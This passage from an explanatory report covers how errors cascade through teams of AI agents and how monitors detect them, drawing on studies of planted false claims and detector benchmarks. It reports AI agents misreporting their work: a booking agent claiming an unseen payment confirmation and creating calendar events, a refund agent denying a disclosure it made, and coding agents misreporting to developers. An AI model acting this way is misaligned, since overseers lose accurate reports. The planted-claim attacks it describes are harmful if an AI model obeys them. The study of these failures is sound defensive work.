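Other companies hold some of the records. In the refund example, the model's provider may have the full messages, the shop has the tool calls, the payment company has the queue that dropped the refund, and the bank has the record of the final payment. The shop can see that the money never arrived, but only the payment company's log can show why. Rao and colleagues cite work describing the same division in AI systems generally, where developers, hosts and application providers each have partial information.

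Some of these companies can't freely share their logs. Rao and colleagues note that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and that contracts with business customers may also forbid sharing them. Their report collects expert opinions and doesn't measure how often these restrictions prevent a check. For refunds, the shop can avoid much of the problem by asking for a status instead of the logs. If its contract with the payment company guarantees a status for each request number, the shop can learn that the refund is still in the queue without seeing anyone else's data.

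## How does one error spread through a chain of agents?

An error that gets past the checks can cause further errors, because the agents doing later jobs treat it as fact. Engineers call this a cascade. The unpaid refund can start one, since several jobs depend on whether the customer has her money.

### Five routes for a false refund

As before, the refund system replies "accepted" and then drops the $245 payment. From there, the error can travel by five routes.

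An error can spread through the text that one agent passes to another. The payment agent tells the reporting agent that the refund is complete. The reporting agent sees only this summary, not the word "accepted", so it has less reason than the payment agent to doubt the claim.

An error can spread through shared memory. The reporting agent writes "refund paid" in the customer's file. When she complains again, a third agent reads the note and tells her she already has the money.

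*Changed databases.* A nightly job reads the note, marks the case as closed and removes the order from the list of refunds awaiting confirmation. The program that looks for overdue payments reads only that list, so it never finds this refund.

One faulty plan can spread an error to several agents at once. A coordinating agent uses the closed case as a model and tells ten worker agents to close each refund case once the refund system replies "accepted". The workers all make the same mistake without reading each other's messages, so comparing their work doesn't reveal it.

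An error can spread through a feedback loop. The third agent's answer goes into the customer's file as a second note. The next agent finds two notes that agree, although the second only repeats the first.

### A booking that became two calendar events

An error moved from an agent's text into records in the flight-booking run described earlier, from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a joint study by the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes. After clicking "Pay", the agent claimed to see a message confirming the payment, but no tool output contained one. The next snapshot still showed the payment form and the "Pay" button. The agent still went on to claim that it saw the reservation details, and it created the two "confirmed" calendar events.

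Checking the booking site before that last step would have kept the error out of the calendar, which other users could see in the scenario. But this was a test of one agent, and the evaluation doesn't show anyone relying on the false events afterwards.

In another test, an agent handling a refund told a customer about her internal risk flags and then reported that it hadn't. A supervisor who read only the report would have started from a false account.

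### When an error keeps growing

Suppose each wrong output causes R further wrong outputs in the next step. After n steps, the total number of wrong outputs, including the first, is

1 + R + R² + … + Rⁿ.

If R = 2, the total number of errors is 7 after two steps and 63 after five. A check that stops a share c of the wrong handovers reduces R to R(1 − c). The number of new errors shrinks at each step if R(1 − c) < 1, or equivalently c > 1 − 1/R. The check therefore has to stop more than half of the wrong handovers if R = 2, and more than 80 percent if R = 5.

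| Wrong handovers stopped | Further errors per wrong output | Total after two steps | Total after five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 7 | 63 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 4.8 | 20.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The table shows that even a mediocre check contains most of the damage, but it assumes that the check gets a fresh chance to catch the error at every handover. A check that lacks a reference for some kind of error will miss that error every time. Suppose a check always catches 75 percent of possible errors and never catches the other 25 percent. The average total after five steps is then 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 63 = 16.5, compared with 2.0 in the table.

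The model also ignores three features of real systems:

- **Saturation.** A team of five agents can't contain 63 misled agents, so growth slows as fewer unaffected agents remain.
- **Self-correction.** Some agents notice a wrong input and fix it. This lowers R, possibly below 1 without any added check.
- **Unequal agents.** An average of 2 may combine a coordinator whose mistakes reach 20 workers with workers whose mistakes reach nobody. Checking the coordinator then prevents far more damage than checking one worker.

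Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, account for differences between agents by measuring how each agent responds to a wrong input and combining these responses along the workflow. On three models, the predicted effects had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.85 with the measured ones, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for a method that went straight from the first input to the final output. Their method was better at ranking the effects than at predicting their size.

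### From one planted claim to group agreement

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model the spread of a false claim much as epidemiologists model a disease. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i relies on the claim in round t. Let β be the chance that one agent's output leads a reader to adopt the claim, and δ the chance that an agent drops it in a given round. Then

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βsⱼ(t))],

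where the product covers every agent j whose output agent i reads. The first term represents agents that keep the claim, and the second represents new adopters. The model therefore allows for both saturation and self-correction.

While few agents hold the claim, it spreads if βρ(A) > δ, where β is the rate at which an agent adopts the claim from another agent it reads, and δ is the rate at which an agent drops it. The matrix A records which agents read which, and its spectral radius, ρ(A), measures how strongly the network feeds back into itself. For five agents, ρ(A) is 4 if every agent reads every other, 2 if a hub exchanges messages with four workers, and 0 in a one-way chain. An agent keeps the claim for about 1/δ rounds, so βρ(A)/δ corresponds to the reproduction number R.

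This condition can't show that a chain is safe. For a chain, ρ(A) is 0, so the condition never predicts growth, even though an error can still pass from the first agent to the last. In Xie and colleagues' own test of a five-agent chain, the planted text reached 92 percent of the agents.

That test used a random codeword, which agents passed on for five rounds. The model matched the results closely, but this is weak support because it had two adjustable parameters and only four points to fit for each network. The codeword also gave the agents nothing to disagree with. On recordings of attacks that used actual false claims, the model's mean squared error was 0.029, or a typical error of about 17 percentage points.

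Xie and colleagues then tested six agent frameworks. In each, they put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in one agent's instructions and counted how many agents repeated it or relied on it.

- In LangChain and MetaGPT, which pass work along a chain, the claim advanced one role at a time.
- In LangGraph and CrewAI, which use a central coordinator, it reached all the workers soon after the coordinator adopted it.
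- In AutoGen and CAMEL, where agents share a conversation, it reached everyone within three steps.

In five frameworks, every agent came to rely on the claim, and in LangChain an average of 89.2 percent did. Some teams included a reviewer or quality-assurance agent, but this didn't reliably stop the spread. Xie and colleagues call the result a false consensus, although the agents only had to use the claim as a premise, without discussing it or agreeing on it. The claim came from instructions that an agent is supposed to trust, so the experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary mistake would spread this far.

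A second experiment put false claims in ordinary messages, and the wording of the claims made a large difference. Claims stated plainly almost never reached the final result, except in one set of MetaGPT tasks, where 46.7 percent did. When the same claims came with a phrase such as "per company policy", they corrupted 85 to 100 percent of final results in most settings. A false security warning was about as effective. In CrewAI, the disguised claims corrupted only 32 to 52 percent of results.

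The infection rate also depended on where the claim was planted. In LangGraph, it was 100 percent for a claim planted in the coordinator and 9.7 percent for one planted in a worker. In CrewAI, the figures were 100 and 15.9 percent.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors do more damage when they are corrected late. A correction at step 2 came after an average of 1.0 contaminated rounds, and one at step 6 after 3.9. But this measure counts the wrong material produced before the correction, so it rises with delay almost by definition and doesn't show that agents resist late corrections more strongly.

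### Checking each claim before passing it on

The defence in *From Spark to Fire* checks messages between agents before they are delivered. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a graph that records the source of each earlier claim and whether anything has confirmed it. Claims that follow from confirmed ones pass. If a claim contradicts a confirmed one, the defence blocks the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence.

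The three modes differ in how they treat claims that are neither confirmed nor contradicted. "Speed" forwards them with a warning, "Balanced" verifies those from influential agents, and "Strict" verifies them all. Retries are limited, so an agent can't hold up the team forever.

The table compares these modes with three alternatives. In self-review, each agent checks its own message. AGrail checks whole messages, and the control-flow guard checks which agent may pass work to which. A result is usable if it completes the task without the false claim.

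| Defence | Results without the false claim | Usable results | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

AGrail and the control-flow guard kept most results free of the false claim, but the task usually failed. Strict used nearly three times as many tokens as Speed for a gain of five points. Protection was also below average in some cases. In LangGraph, Speed protected only 58.3 percent of results against claims disguised as company policy.

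Blocking was essential to the defence. When Xie and colleagues kept the checks but removed the blocking, only 3.1 percent of results were free of the false claim, compared with 2.2 percent with no defence. Without the checks, 14.4 percent were free of it, and without splitting messages into claims, 40 percent were, with large variation between runs.

In LangGraph, Speed reduced the fitted value of β from 0.42 to 0.07, as if it had stopped 83 percent of wrong handovers. The share of agents affected by the end fell from 80 to 18 percent because the defence slowed the claim enough for the task to finish before the claim reached most agents. But the fitted δ fell to zero, so βρ(A) was still greater than δ, and the model predicts that the claim would keep spreading in a longer run.

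The verification step relied on a language model and a knowledge base that the researchers built. An organization would need its own references to get similar results. If the verifier ever marked a false claim as confirmed, it would also let later copies of that claim through, as with the contaminated references described earlier.

### Do more agents mean more errors?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. It reports that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked independently and by a factor of 4.4 when a coordinator checked their work.

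The factor of 17 estimates how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text in the recorded runs. It doesn't mean that one wrong answer became 17. The independent agents never read each other's messages, so they couldn't have passed errors to each other.

The 17.2 figure also can't be a ratio of failure rates. According to *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), if n agents each do a separate subtask and have the same chance of error as a single agent, the team fails at most n times as often. The teams in the experiment had no more than four agents, so the ratio could be at most four. With a 10 percent error rate, four agents would produce at least one error in 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34 percent of tasks, or 3.4 times the rate for one agent.

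Kim and colleagues also found that teams failed whole tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The next table compares their trace-based factor with failure ratios calculated from their average scores on two benchmarks. A ratio below 1 means the team failed less often than a single agent.

| Team structure | Trace-based factor | Failure ratio, financial analysis | Failure ratio, Minecraft planning |
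|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents, answers joined at the end | 17.2 | 0.69 | 1.92 |
| All agents debate | 7.8 | 0.60 | 1.55 |
| Coordinator plus messages between workers | 5.1 | 0.61 | 1.51 |
| Coordinator only | 4.4 | 0.57 | 1.66 |

The type of task mattered more than the team structure. In financial analysis, agents could study regulations, company filings and operations separately and then combine their findings. The steps in the Minecraft tasks had to be done in order, and dividing them among agents mainly wasted effort. One team assigned separate agents to look up a recipe and check the inventory, though the recipe lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

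The trace-based factor had no statistically significant relationship with performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams. The experiment used models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models may give different ratios. The results support having a coordinator check the work on some tasks, but they don't provide a value of R.

### Why some errors die out

Whether an error spreads often depends on what the receiving agents know. Yu and colleagues planted factual errors in teams of agents that answered questions using several documents. When the error was in input shared by all the agents, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received the error, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points, probably because the others still had the correct information.

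The refund note is closer to the first case. Every later agent that reads the customer's file sees the same false statement, and none sees the bank's record unless something makes it check.

However, an agent may accept a wrong answer even when it has enough information to reject it. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) examines single handovers in which the receiving agent has that information. Some agents cited the correct evidence in their reasoning but still adopted the wrong answer. This is a reason to have ordinary code compare the note with the ledger, instead of relying on an agent to choose correctly between them.

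Whether a model flags an error also depends on where the error seems to come from. In the maths problems in *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), models rarely flagged a wrong claim labelled as their own thought, but often flagged the identical claim when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or stored memory. A handover could therefore help, because the next agent receives the error from outside. But models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error, so flagging it more often didn't make their final answers more accurate. If an agent in a chain corrected an error without mentioning it, the wrong claim would also stay in place for the next agent to read.

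*Detection Without Correction* (2026) separates an agent's decision to revise an answer from the result of the revision. If an agent revises 80 percent of the wrong answers it receives and gets half of those revisions right, it corrects only 40 percent of the wrong answers. Measuring only how often agents notice a problem would make a chain of such agents look much safer than it is.

Other measurements can make errors seem to spread more than they do. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a team of three travel-planning agents with planted errors. When one agent reported a teammate's mistake, an LLM judge counted the report as a new hallucination. Studies that use such a judge can therefore count corrections as spread. Xie and colleagues avoided this in their framework tests by excluding cases where an agent rejected the claim.

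### How much evidence comes from real use?

Much of the published advice on cascades, such as Adversa AI's guide, comes without measurements. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) present the examples in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* as potential failures and say there is little precedent for governing such systems. Their list is useful for deciding what to test. It includes "conformity bias", where agents reinforce each other's errors, and "monoculture collapse", where agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.

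The observed failures above come from experiments. Researchers planted most of the errors, though the calendar agent made its own during a test. None of these studies measured how far an error spread among agents serving real customers.

Evidence from real use is better for the first step of a cascade than for later steps. Yang and colleagues, for example, found cases of coding agents misreporting their work to developers, but didn't measure how many later outputs relied on the false claims.

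A company could estimate R from its own records if every output stored links to the notes and database entries it used. It could start from a note known to be false, find the outputs that relied on that note, and count how many were wrong. In the refund example, the false note directly caused two errors, the closed case and the second note. However, an estimate based on one known error could be far from the average, and the count would miss errors that nobody discovers.

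## How early can a spreading failure be detected?

An alarm about the false refund note is more useful before the nightly job closes the case than after. How early an alarm can come depends partly on what the detector looks for. A detector that looks for a single wrong step, such as the payment agent's claim that the refund is complete, may need only one event. One that looks for a rise in errors, such as several dropped refunds in one afternoon, needs several events. One that tries to predict a violation, for example by estimating the chance that a refund will miss its deadline, needs records of similar earlier runs.

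### Delay and lead time in a ten-step run

| Step | Event | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The intake agent works out that the shop owes $245 | |
| 2 | The payment agent requests the refund, and the refund system replies "accepted" | |
| 3 | The payment agent tells the reporting agent that the refund is complete | Error |
| 4 | The reporting agent writes "refund paid" in the customer's file | |
| 5 | A nightly job closes the case | |
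| 6 | A scheduled check compares closed cases with the ledger | Alarm |
| 7 | The customer complains again | |
| 8 | A third agent reads the note | |
| 9 | The third agent tells her that she already has the money | Harm |
| 10 | The run ends | |

The scheduled check has a detection delay of three steps, from the error to the alarm, and a lead time of three steps, from the alarm to the harm. Other checks on the same run would give different figures:

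| Check | Alarm | Detection delay | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the payment agent's message with the ledger before delivering it | Step 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Compare closed cases with the ledger | Step 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Review the finished trace | Step 10 | 7 | −1 |

All three checks correctly identify the run as a failure, so an accuracy test on finished traces would score them equally. Such a test can also make detection look too easy, because a finished trace contains later clues. The second complaint suggests something went wrong with the refund, but no detector can use it at step 3 because it hasn't happened yet.

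Lead time also depends on what counts as the harm. If the shop counts closing the case at step 5 as the harm, the scheduled check's lead time falls from three steps to minus one. A lead time means little without a false-alarm rate, because a detector that raised an alarm at step 1 of every run would have the longest possible lead time.

### Adding up evidence from many checks

Suppose the shop looks for each refund in the ledger a minute after the call. Normally 2 percent of these checks fail, mostly because the ledger is slow. When a fault makes the refund system drop payments, 20 percent fail. One failed check therefore doesn't show that the refund system is faulty, though the shop should still investigate each one.

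The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, comes from industrial quality control and adds up the evidence from successive checks. Each result changes a score by the logarithm of how much more likely that result is during a fault:

- Failure: ln(0.20 / 0.02) ≈ +2.30
- Pass: ln(0.80 / 0.98) ≈ −0.20

The score never falls below zero, so a long series of passes can't hide a fault that starts later. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 4.6. Two failures in a row are enough, and so are three failures close together:

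| Check | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Score | 0 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 6.3 (alarm) |

During the fault, the score rises by an average of 0.20 × 2.30 − 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.30 per check, so it takes roughly 4.6 / 0.30 ≈ 15 checks to reach the threshold. In normal operation, the score tends to fall by about 0.15 per check until it reaches zero. A general result for this test guarantees an average of at least about e^4.6 ≈ 100 checks between false alarms, and a full calculation with these numbers gives an average of about 1,300.

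A higher threshold reduces false alarms but increases the delay:

| Threshold | Failures in a row that trigger it | Mean delay during a fault | Mean checks between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 1 | 5 checks | 50 |
| 4.6 | 2 | 15 checks | 1,300 |
| 6.9 | 3 | 23 checks | 15,000 |

If the shop makes 20 refunds an hour, the middle threshold detects the fault after about 45 minutes and gives a false alarm every 65 hours. The highest threshold takes about 70 minutes but gives a false alarm only every 750 hours.

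The test is much slower to detect a fault smaller than the one it was designed for. If the failure rate rises only to 5 percent, the score still tends to fall, and it takes about 170 checks on average to reach the middle threshold. The calculation assumes that checks fail independently. If two agents repeat the same false note, the two failed checks can be enough to trigger an alarm, even though they have a single cause.

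### A sequential test for agents

*E-valuator* (2025) applies the same kind of reasoning to single runs. It takes the scores that a verifier, such as an LLM judge, gives an agent as it works, and tests whether they look more like the scores of unsuccessful runs or of successful ones. Tests of this kind rely on the ratio

M = probability of these scores in an unsuccessful run / probability of these scores in a successful run.

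If both probabilities are exactly right, the chance that M ever reaches 20 during a successful run is at most 1 in 20. An operator who stops a run when M reaches 20 can therefore check M after every step and still stop no more than 5 percent of successful runs. CUSUM instead controls the average time between false alarms, which suits a service that runs all year.

The operator doesn't know the two probabilities and has to estimate them from past runs with known outcomes. *E-valuator* includes a procedure that controls the false-alarm rate even when the estimates are imperfect, but it can't improve the verifier. If a judge gives high scores to runs that end in "accepted" and a polite message, those scores contain no evidence of failure for the test to accumulate.

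### AgentForesight

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, trained a model to look directly for the "decisive error", the earliest step whose correction would have turned a failure into a success. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model with about 7 billion parameters. After every step, their version receives the agent team's messages and tool results, but not later steps or the final result, and outputs "continue" or "alarm". An alarm also identifies the step and the agent at fault.

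The training and test data contain 2,272 runs of coding, maths and "agentic" tasks, the last of which mostly involve web research. The 1,158 successful runs all matched a reference answer or passed tests and contained no tool errors, and GPT-5.4 judged that every turn served its goal. The researchers produced some of the 1,114 failures by planting an error in a successful run and keeping the result if the task then failed. The rest failed naturally, and GPT-5.4 proposed which step was decisive before separate GPT-5.4 calls checked the proposal. All 247 coding failures and 333 of the 397 maths failures contained planted errors, while 322 of the 470 agentic failures were natural.

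In the first stage of training, the model saw pairs of partial runs that differed by one turn. One ended just before the decisive error, where the right answer was "continue", and the other ended just after it, where the right answer was "alarm". The second stage rewarded the model for giving the correct verdict, naming a step close to the right one, and naming the right agent.

The researchers tested the model on 169 successful and 163 failed runs that they had kept out of training. In the table, exact-step F1 combines the share of failures in which an auditor named the exact step with the share of its alarms in which it did so.

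| Auditor | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures with the exact step named | Exact-step F1 | Seconds per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight | 2.4% | 59.5% | 66.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.2% | 54.0% | 46.6 | 25.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.9% | 38.0% | 29.7 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.8% | 38.0% | 27.4 | 3.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.6% | 33.1% | 25.5 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before the training | 46.2% | 36.2% | 21.1 | 2.3 |

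The published scores imply that AgentForesight raised an alarm in 125 of the 163 failures. It named the exact step in 97 of these and a different step in 28, and it missed the other 38 failures.

The low false-alarm rate is the most impressive result, because an auditor that answers after every step has many chances to be wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Pro interrupted 43 percent of successful runs. Runs in the data set average 11.5 turns, so if errors at different turns were independent, a false-alarm rate of just under 5 percent per turn would be enough to produce that result. But the comparison left out the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and none of the general-purpose models had trained on these labels.

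Zhang and colleagues argue that an outside auditor works better than an agent that checks itself. Their evidence is that the same Qwen model scored only 23.4 at self-reflection. But the untrained model scored 21.1 as an outside auditor, so training probably explains nearly all of the improvement.

AgentForesight also did much worse on agentic tasks, where most failures were natural, with an exact-step F1 of 48.7 compared with 78.9 on coding and 77.4 on maths. Agentic tasks may simply be harder to audit, but an operator should still expect results closer to 48.7, because errors in real use are natural.

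On Who&When, a separate collection of failed runs, AgentForesight reportedly identified the exact step 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 38.1 percent for GPT-4.1. The reported percentages can't all refer to the same set of runs, because AgentForesight's fit 26 runs or a multiple of 26, while Gemini's fit 43 or 86. Each percentage probably covers only the runs in which that auditor raised an alarm, so the comparison leaves out failures the auditor missed. Who&When also contains no successful runs, so it can't measure false alarms.

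When AgentForesight raised an alarm on a failure in the main test, the step it blamed was on average 0.59 steps from the labelled one, compared with 1.77 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These figures measure how accurately each auditor located the error, not how soon it raised the alarm. An auditor that raised its alarm at step 9 and correctly blamed step 3 would score zero, the best possible result, despite a delay of six steps. Zhang and colleagues don't report the delay between the error and the alarm, or how much time the alarms left before any harm.

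They warn operators not to treat the model's verdicts as "hard kill switches". They recommend showing how confident each alarm is, using several levels of intervention, and involving a person where safety is critical. Three of the model's four false alarms came from maths runs in which a tool reported a mismatch and the checking agent then resolved it. In one, the tool reported that 13 didn't equal 11, and the agent reworked the algebra and confirmed the right answer, 11. An automatic stop would have ended the run while the agent was correcting the problem. If only 1 percent of an operator's runs fail, about three-quarters of the alarms would be false at the measured rates.

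### Estimating the chance of a future violation

Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, describes software that learns a model of an agent's behaviour while the agent works. The model is a Markov decision process, which consists of

- states, such as "refund accepted" or "refund settled";
- the actions available in each state;
- the probability of each next state after each action.

AgentGuard turns the agent's logged tool calls into moves between states and estimates each move's probability from how often it occurs. A probabilistic model checker then calculates quantities such as the chance that the agent will eventually reach a given state. AgentGuard can alert a person or trigger an automatic response when one of these quantities crosses a limit.

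Suppose 95 percent of accepted refunds settle within a day. Of the other 5 percent, 60 percent settle before the three-day deadline and 40 percent miss it.

- Chance of missing the deadline, just after "accepted": 0.05 × 0.40 = 2 percent
- Chance of missing it if the refund hasn't settled after a day: 40 percent

With a 30 percent limit, the shop would get a warning two days before the deadline. The warning still depends on a ledger query, while the model shows how serious a one-day delay is.

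Koohestani illustrates the method with RepairAgent, an agent that fixes software bugs. Its states include "understand the bug" and "try to fix the bug". A low probability of reaching a fix might justify human help, and a high expected number of further steps might mean the agent is stuck in a loop. But the paper is a proof of concept with no measured detection results, so it's unclear how often such warnings would be right.

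AgentGuard's maximum probability of success is also easy to misread, because it assumes that the agent makes the best available choice at every point. An agent that habitually chooses the wrong tool can have a high maximum and still fail most of the time. Pro2Guard instead uses a Markov chain, which includes the agent's usual choices in its probabilities and is therefore better suited to predicting what the agent will do.

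Both kinds of model rely on future behaviour resembling past behaviour. Suppose the refund system dropped 20 of the last 1,000 refunds and then a fault raises the drop rate to 20 percent. After another 50 refunds, 10 of them dropped, the estimate is only 30 / 1,050 ≈ 2.9 percent. The latest 50 refunds alone would give the correct 20 percent, but a sample that small is unreliable. When the true rate is 2 percent, it would show either no drops or a rate of at least 4 percent about 63 percent of the time. A new language model, a changed prompt or an updated tool can also make the old counts misleading. The shop could use CUSUM to detect such a change and then restart the count.

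The predictions also depend on the states, which developers define by hand in AgentGuard. If a developer combines "accepted" and "paid" into one state, the model can't estimate the chance that an accepted refund goes unpaid.

### Detectors that look at how agents influence each other

A spreading failure may change the way agents interact before any message looks wrong. *Auditing Cascading Risks in Multi-Agent Systems via Semantic-Geometric Co-Evolution* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to detect this change. In each round of a conversation, the system maps the agents as a network. The link from one agent to another is stronger if the first agent's message resembles the second's previous message, and weaker if the first agent's message seems incoherent.

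The system then calculates the curvature of each link:

κ = 1 − W / d.

Here d is the distance between the two agents in the network, and W measures how far one agent's contacts are from the other's. If two neighbouring agents have the same contacts, d = 1 and W = 0, so κ = 1. This may indicate an echo chamber, in which agents repeat each other. If their contacts are on average two links apart, κ = −1, and the link joining the two agents may be a bottleneck between two groups.

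A model trained on normal runs predicts the next round's messages and curvature, and a large prediction error raises an alarm. Luo and colleagues tested this on about 2,000 normal and 2,000 risky simulated runs, each with 12 to 15 agents. Some risky runs contained attacks, and others contained ordinary problems such as limited memory, slow replies and overloaded agents.

| Detector | AUROC, attacks | AUROC, natural failures | Lead time, attacks | Lead time, natural failures |
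|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message content only | 0.71 | 0.62 | 5.8 rounds | 0.4 rounds |
| Curvature only | 0.77 | 0.69 | 7.4 rounds | 1.2 rounds |
| Network structure without curvature | 0.75 | 0.77 | 7.2 rounds | 2.6 rounds |
| Content and curvature together | 0.88 | 0.83 | 10.2 rounds | 3.4 rounds |

Using both signals also reduced false alarms. High curvature can simply mean that agents are working closely together. On normal periods that Luo and colleagues selected for high curvature, the combined detector raised false alarms 7 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for curvature alone.

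The lead times are less useful than they appear because they end at the first message that openly breaks a rule, not at the harm. The researchers also designed the attack runs so that the early messages contained no open violation, so the length of the warning depends partly on how long each scenario delayed one. The figure of 3.4 rounds for natural failures is even harder to interpret. According to the paper, no violations were detected in the messages from these runs, so it's unclear which event the lead time ends at. The lead-time measure also ignores any alarm that sounded before the risk began.

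*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) measures influence differently, by estimating how much one agent's activity helps to predict another's, beyond what the second agent's own history predicts. It does this for messages, shared memory, tool use and technical data such as response times, and it needs no training on past runs.

CASPIAN puts these estimates into a matrix and calculates its two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂, which measure the strength of the two strongest patterns of influence. It flags a possible cascade when λ₁ and the sum λ₁ + λ₂ both grow and the gap g = 1 − λ₂/λ₁ shrinks. For example, if λ₁ rises from 2.0 to 2.5 and λ₂ from 0.6 to 1.5, the gap shrinks from 0.7 to 0.4. CASPIAN then raises an alarm immediately if certain other conditions hold. Otherwise it waits about 1/g turns, here three, to check whether the pattern lasts.

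As published, one of those conditions adds almost nothing to the test. It requires the relative change in λ₂/λ₁ to be greater than the absolute change. Because the ratio can't exceed 1, this is practically always true when the ratio rises. In the example, the ratio goes from 0.3 to 0.6, a relative change of 1.0 and an absolute change of 0.3. This matters for false alarms because the condition is supposed to separate cascades from ordinary bursts of activity.

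Venkatesh and colleagues ran 727 scenarios, 558 of them attacks, in each of four agent frameworks, or 2,908 runs in total. Overall, CASPIAN raised an alarm within five turns of the start of the attack in 74.3 percent of cases. In the AutoGen framework, the figure was 79.2 percent, compared with 52.1 percent for the best competing detector and 44.1 percent for an LLM judge that read the last ten turns. CASPIAN added less than 1 percent to the running time.

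CASPIAN caught 79 percent of attacks when set to flag 5 percent of harmless runs. But that result uses the strongest evidence found anywhere in a finished run, while the live alarm follows the rules above. The 5 percent therefore doesn't measure how often the live alarm would interrupt normal work.

"Within five turns" also describes the detection delay, not the lead time, and five turns may be too long. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues described earlier, a false claim reached every agent in AutoGen within three steps. A step in one study may not equal a turn in the other, but the comparison shows that an alarm can be early by this measure and still come after the claim has spread.

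A more basic limitation is that detectors of this kind may miss ordinary errors. If the refund note is false, the nightly job and the third agent read it in the same order and use it in the same way as they would a true one, so the pattern of influence may look normal. CASPIAN's results come from attacks, so they don't show whether it would detect such an error.

### Comparison with a state check at each handover

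A detector can use outside evidence during a run, or it can learn from outside evidence beforehand and then read only the agents' output. Of the methods above, only those connected to a record use outside evidence during a run.

| Method | What it reads during a run | Independent ground truth during the run? | Outside evidence used beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on ledger checks | Results of the checks | Yes | Past failure rates |
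| *E-valuator* | A verifier's scores | Only if the verifier uses it | Outcomes of past runs |
| AgentForesight | Messages and tool results | No separate check | Reference answers and tests |
| AgentGuard | Logged events | Only if the events include queries to records | None required |
| Semantic-geometric auditing | Messages and links between agents | No | Runs known to be normal |
| CASPIAN | Messages, memory, tool use and technical data | No separate check | None |

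Tool results can contain good evidence. If an agent queries the ledger and then misreports the answer, AgentForesight can catch the contradiction. But if no agent queries the ledger, AgentForesight has only the word "accepted" to judge the claim by.

In the ten-step run, a plain state check catches the false claim at the handover in step 3, with no delay and a lead time of six steps. It needs one database query and no training. It also gives the reporting agent a specific problem to act on, namely that the ledger contains no payment for order 1043. A CASPIAN alarm would identify the agents that seem to be spreading the problem, but somebody would still have to find out which claim was false.

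The state check works only when there is a record to query. In one of the failures that Zhang and colleagues describe, a managing agent was asked whether cypress and ajuga are both plant genera, and answered "yes" without looking anything up. No order table or ledger could expose that mistake. AgentForesight flagged the answer as incorrect at step 1, one step before the labelled error.

Zhang and colleagues, Venkatesh and colleagues, Luo and colleagues, and Koohestani don't compare their methods with a state check at each handover, so it is unclear how many failures their detectors would catch that the simpler check would miss. A fair experiment would run the detectors and the state check on the same tasks, with both natural and planted errors. It would report false alarms per successful run, missed failures, how long after the error each alarm came, and how much time was left before a harm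 defined in advance.

Until someone publishes such a comparison, a shop has good reason to start with state checks wherever it has a suitable record. It can feed the results into CUSUM to find faults that affect many refunds. A trained auditor makes more sense for the remaining work, where a person can follow up on its alarms by looking for evidence that no database holds.

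## What can be done when a check fails, and is there time?

An alarm prevents harm only if a person or a program can act on it before the agent's action becomes irreversible. Counting from the moment the agent acts, the times have to satisfy

detection + decision + stopping < time until the action is irreversible.

Suppose the shop collects refunds in a batch before sending them to the bank. A check compares the batch with the order table every 5 minutes, a person needs 20 minutes to decide how to respond to an alarm, and removing a refund from the batch takes 1 minute. In the worst case, a wrong refund enters the batch just after a check, so stopping it takes 5 + 20 + 1 = 26 minutes.

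| Time until the bank gets the refund | A person decides, then software stops the refund | Software holds the refund, then a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Stopped after 26 minutes, with 4 to spare | Held after 6 minutes, with 24 to spare |
| 15 minutes | 11 minutes too late | Held after 6 minutes, with 9 to spare |

Faster checks can't stop a payment from leaving in the 15-minute batch, because the person's decision alone takes 20 minutes. An automatic hold can, because it keeps the money in the shop's account until the person has decided. If the alarm was false, the customer has to wait for a later batch.

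The shop should base this calculation on its slowest cases rather than its averages. If two alarms arrive together and one person handles them in turn, stopping the second refund takes up to 46 minutes, which is too long even for the 30-minute batch. The time available also varies. If the bank collects a batch every half hour, a refund that joins 10 minutes before collection leaves only 10 minutes to stop it. An email takes effect almost immediately, so the check has to happen before it is sent.

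### Seven responses

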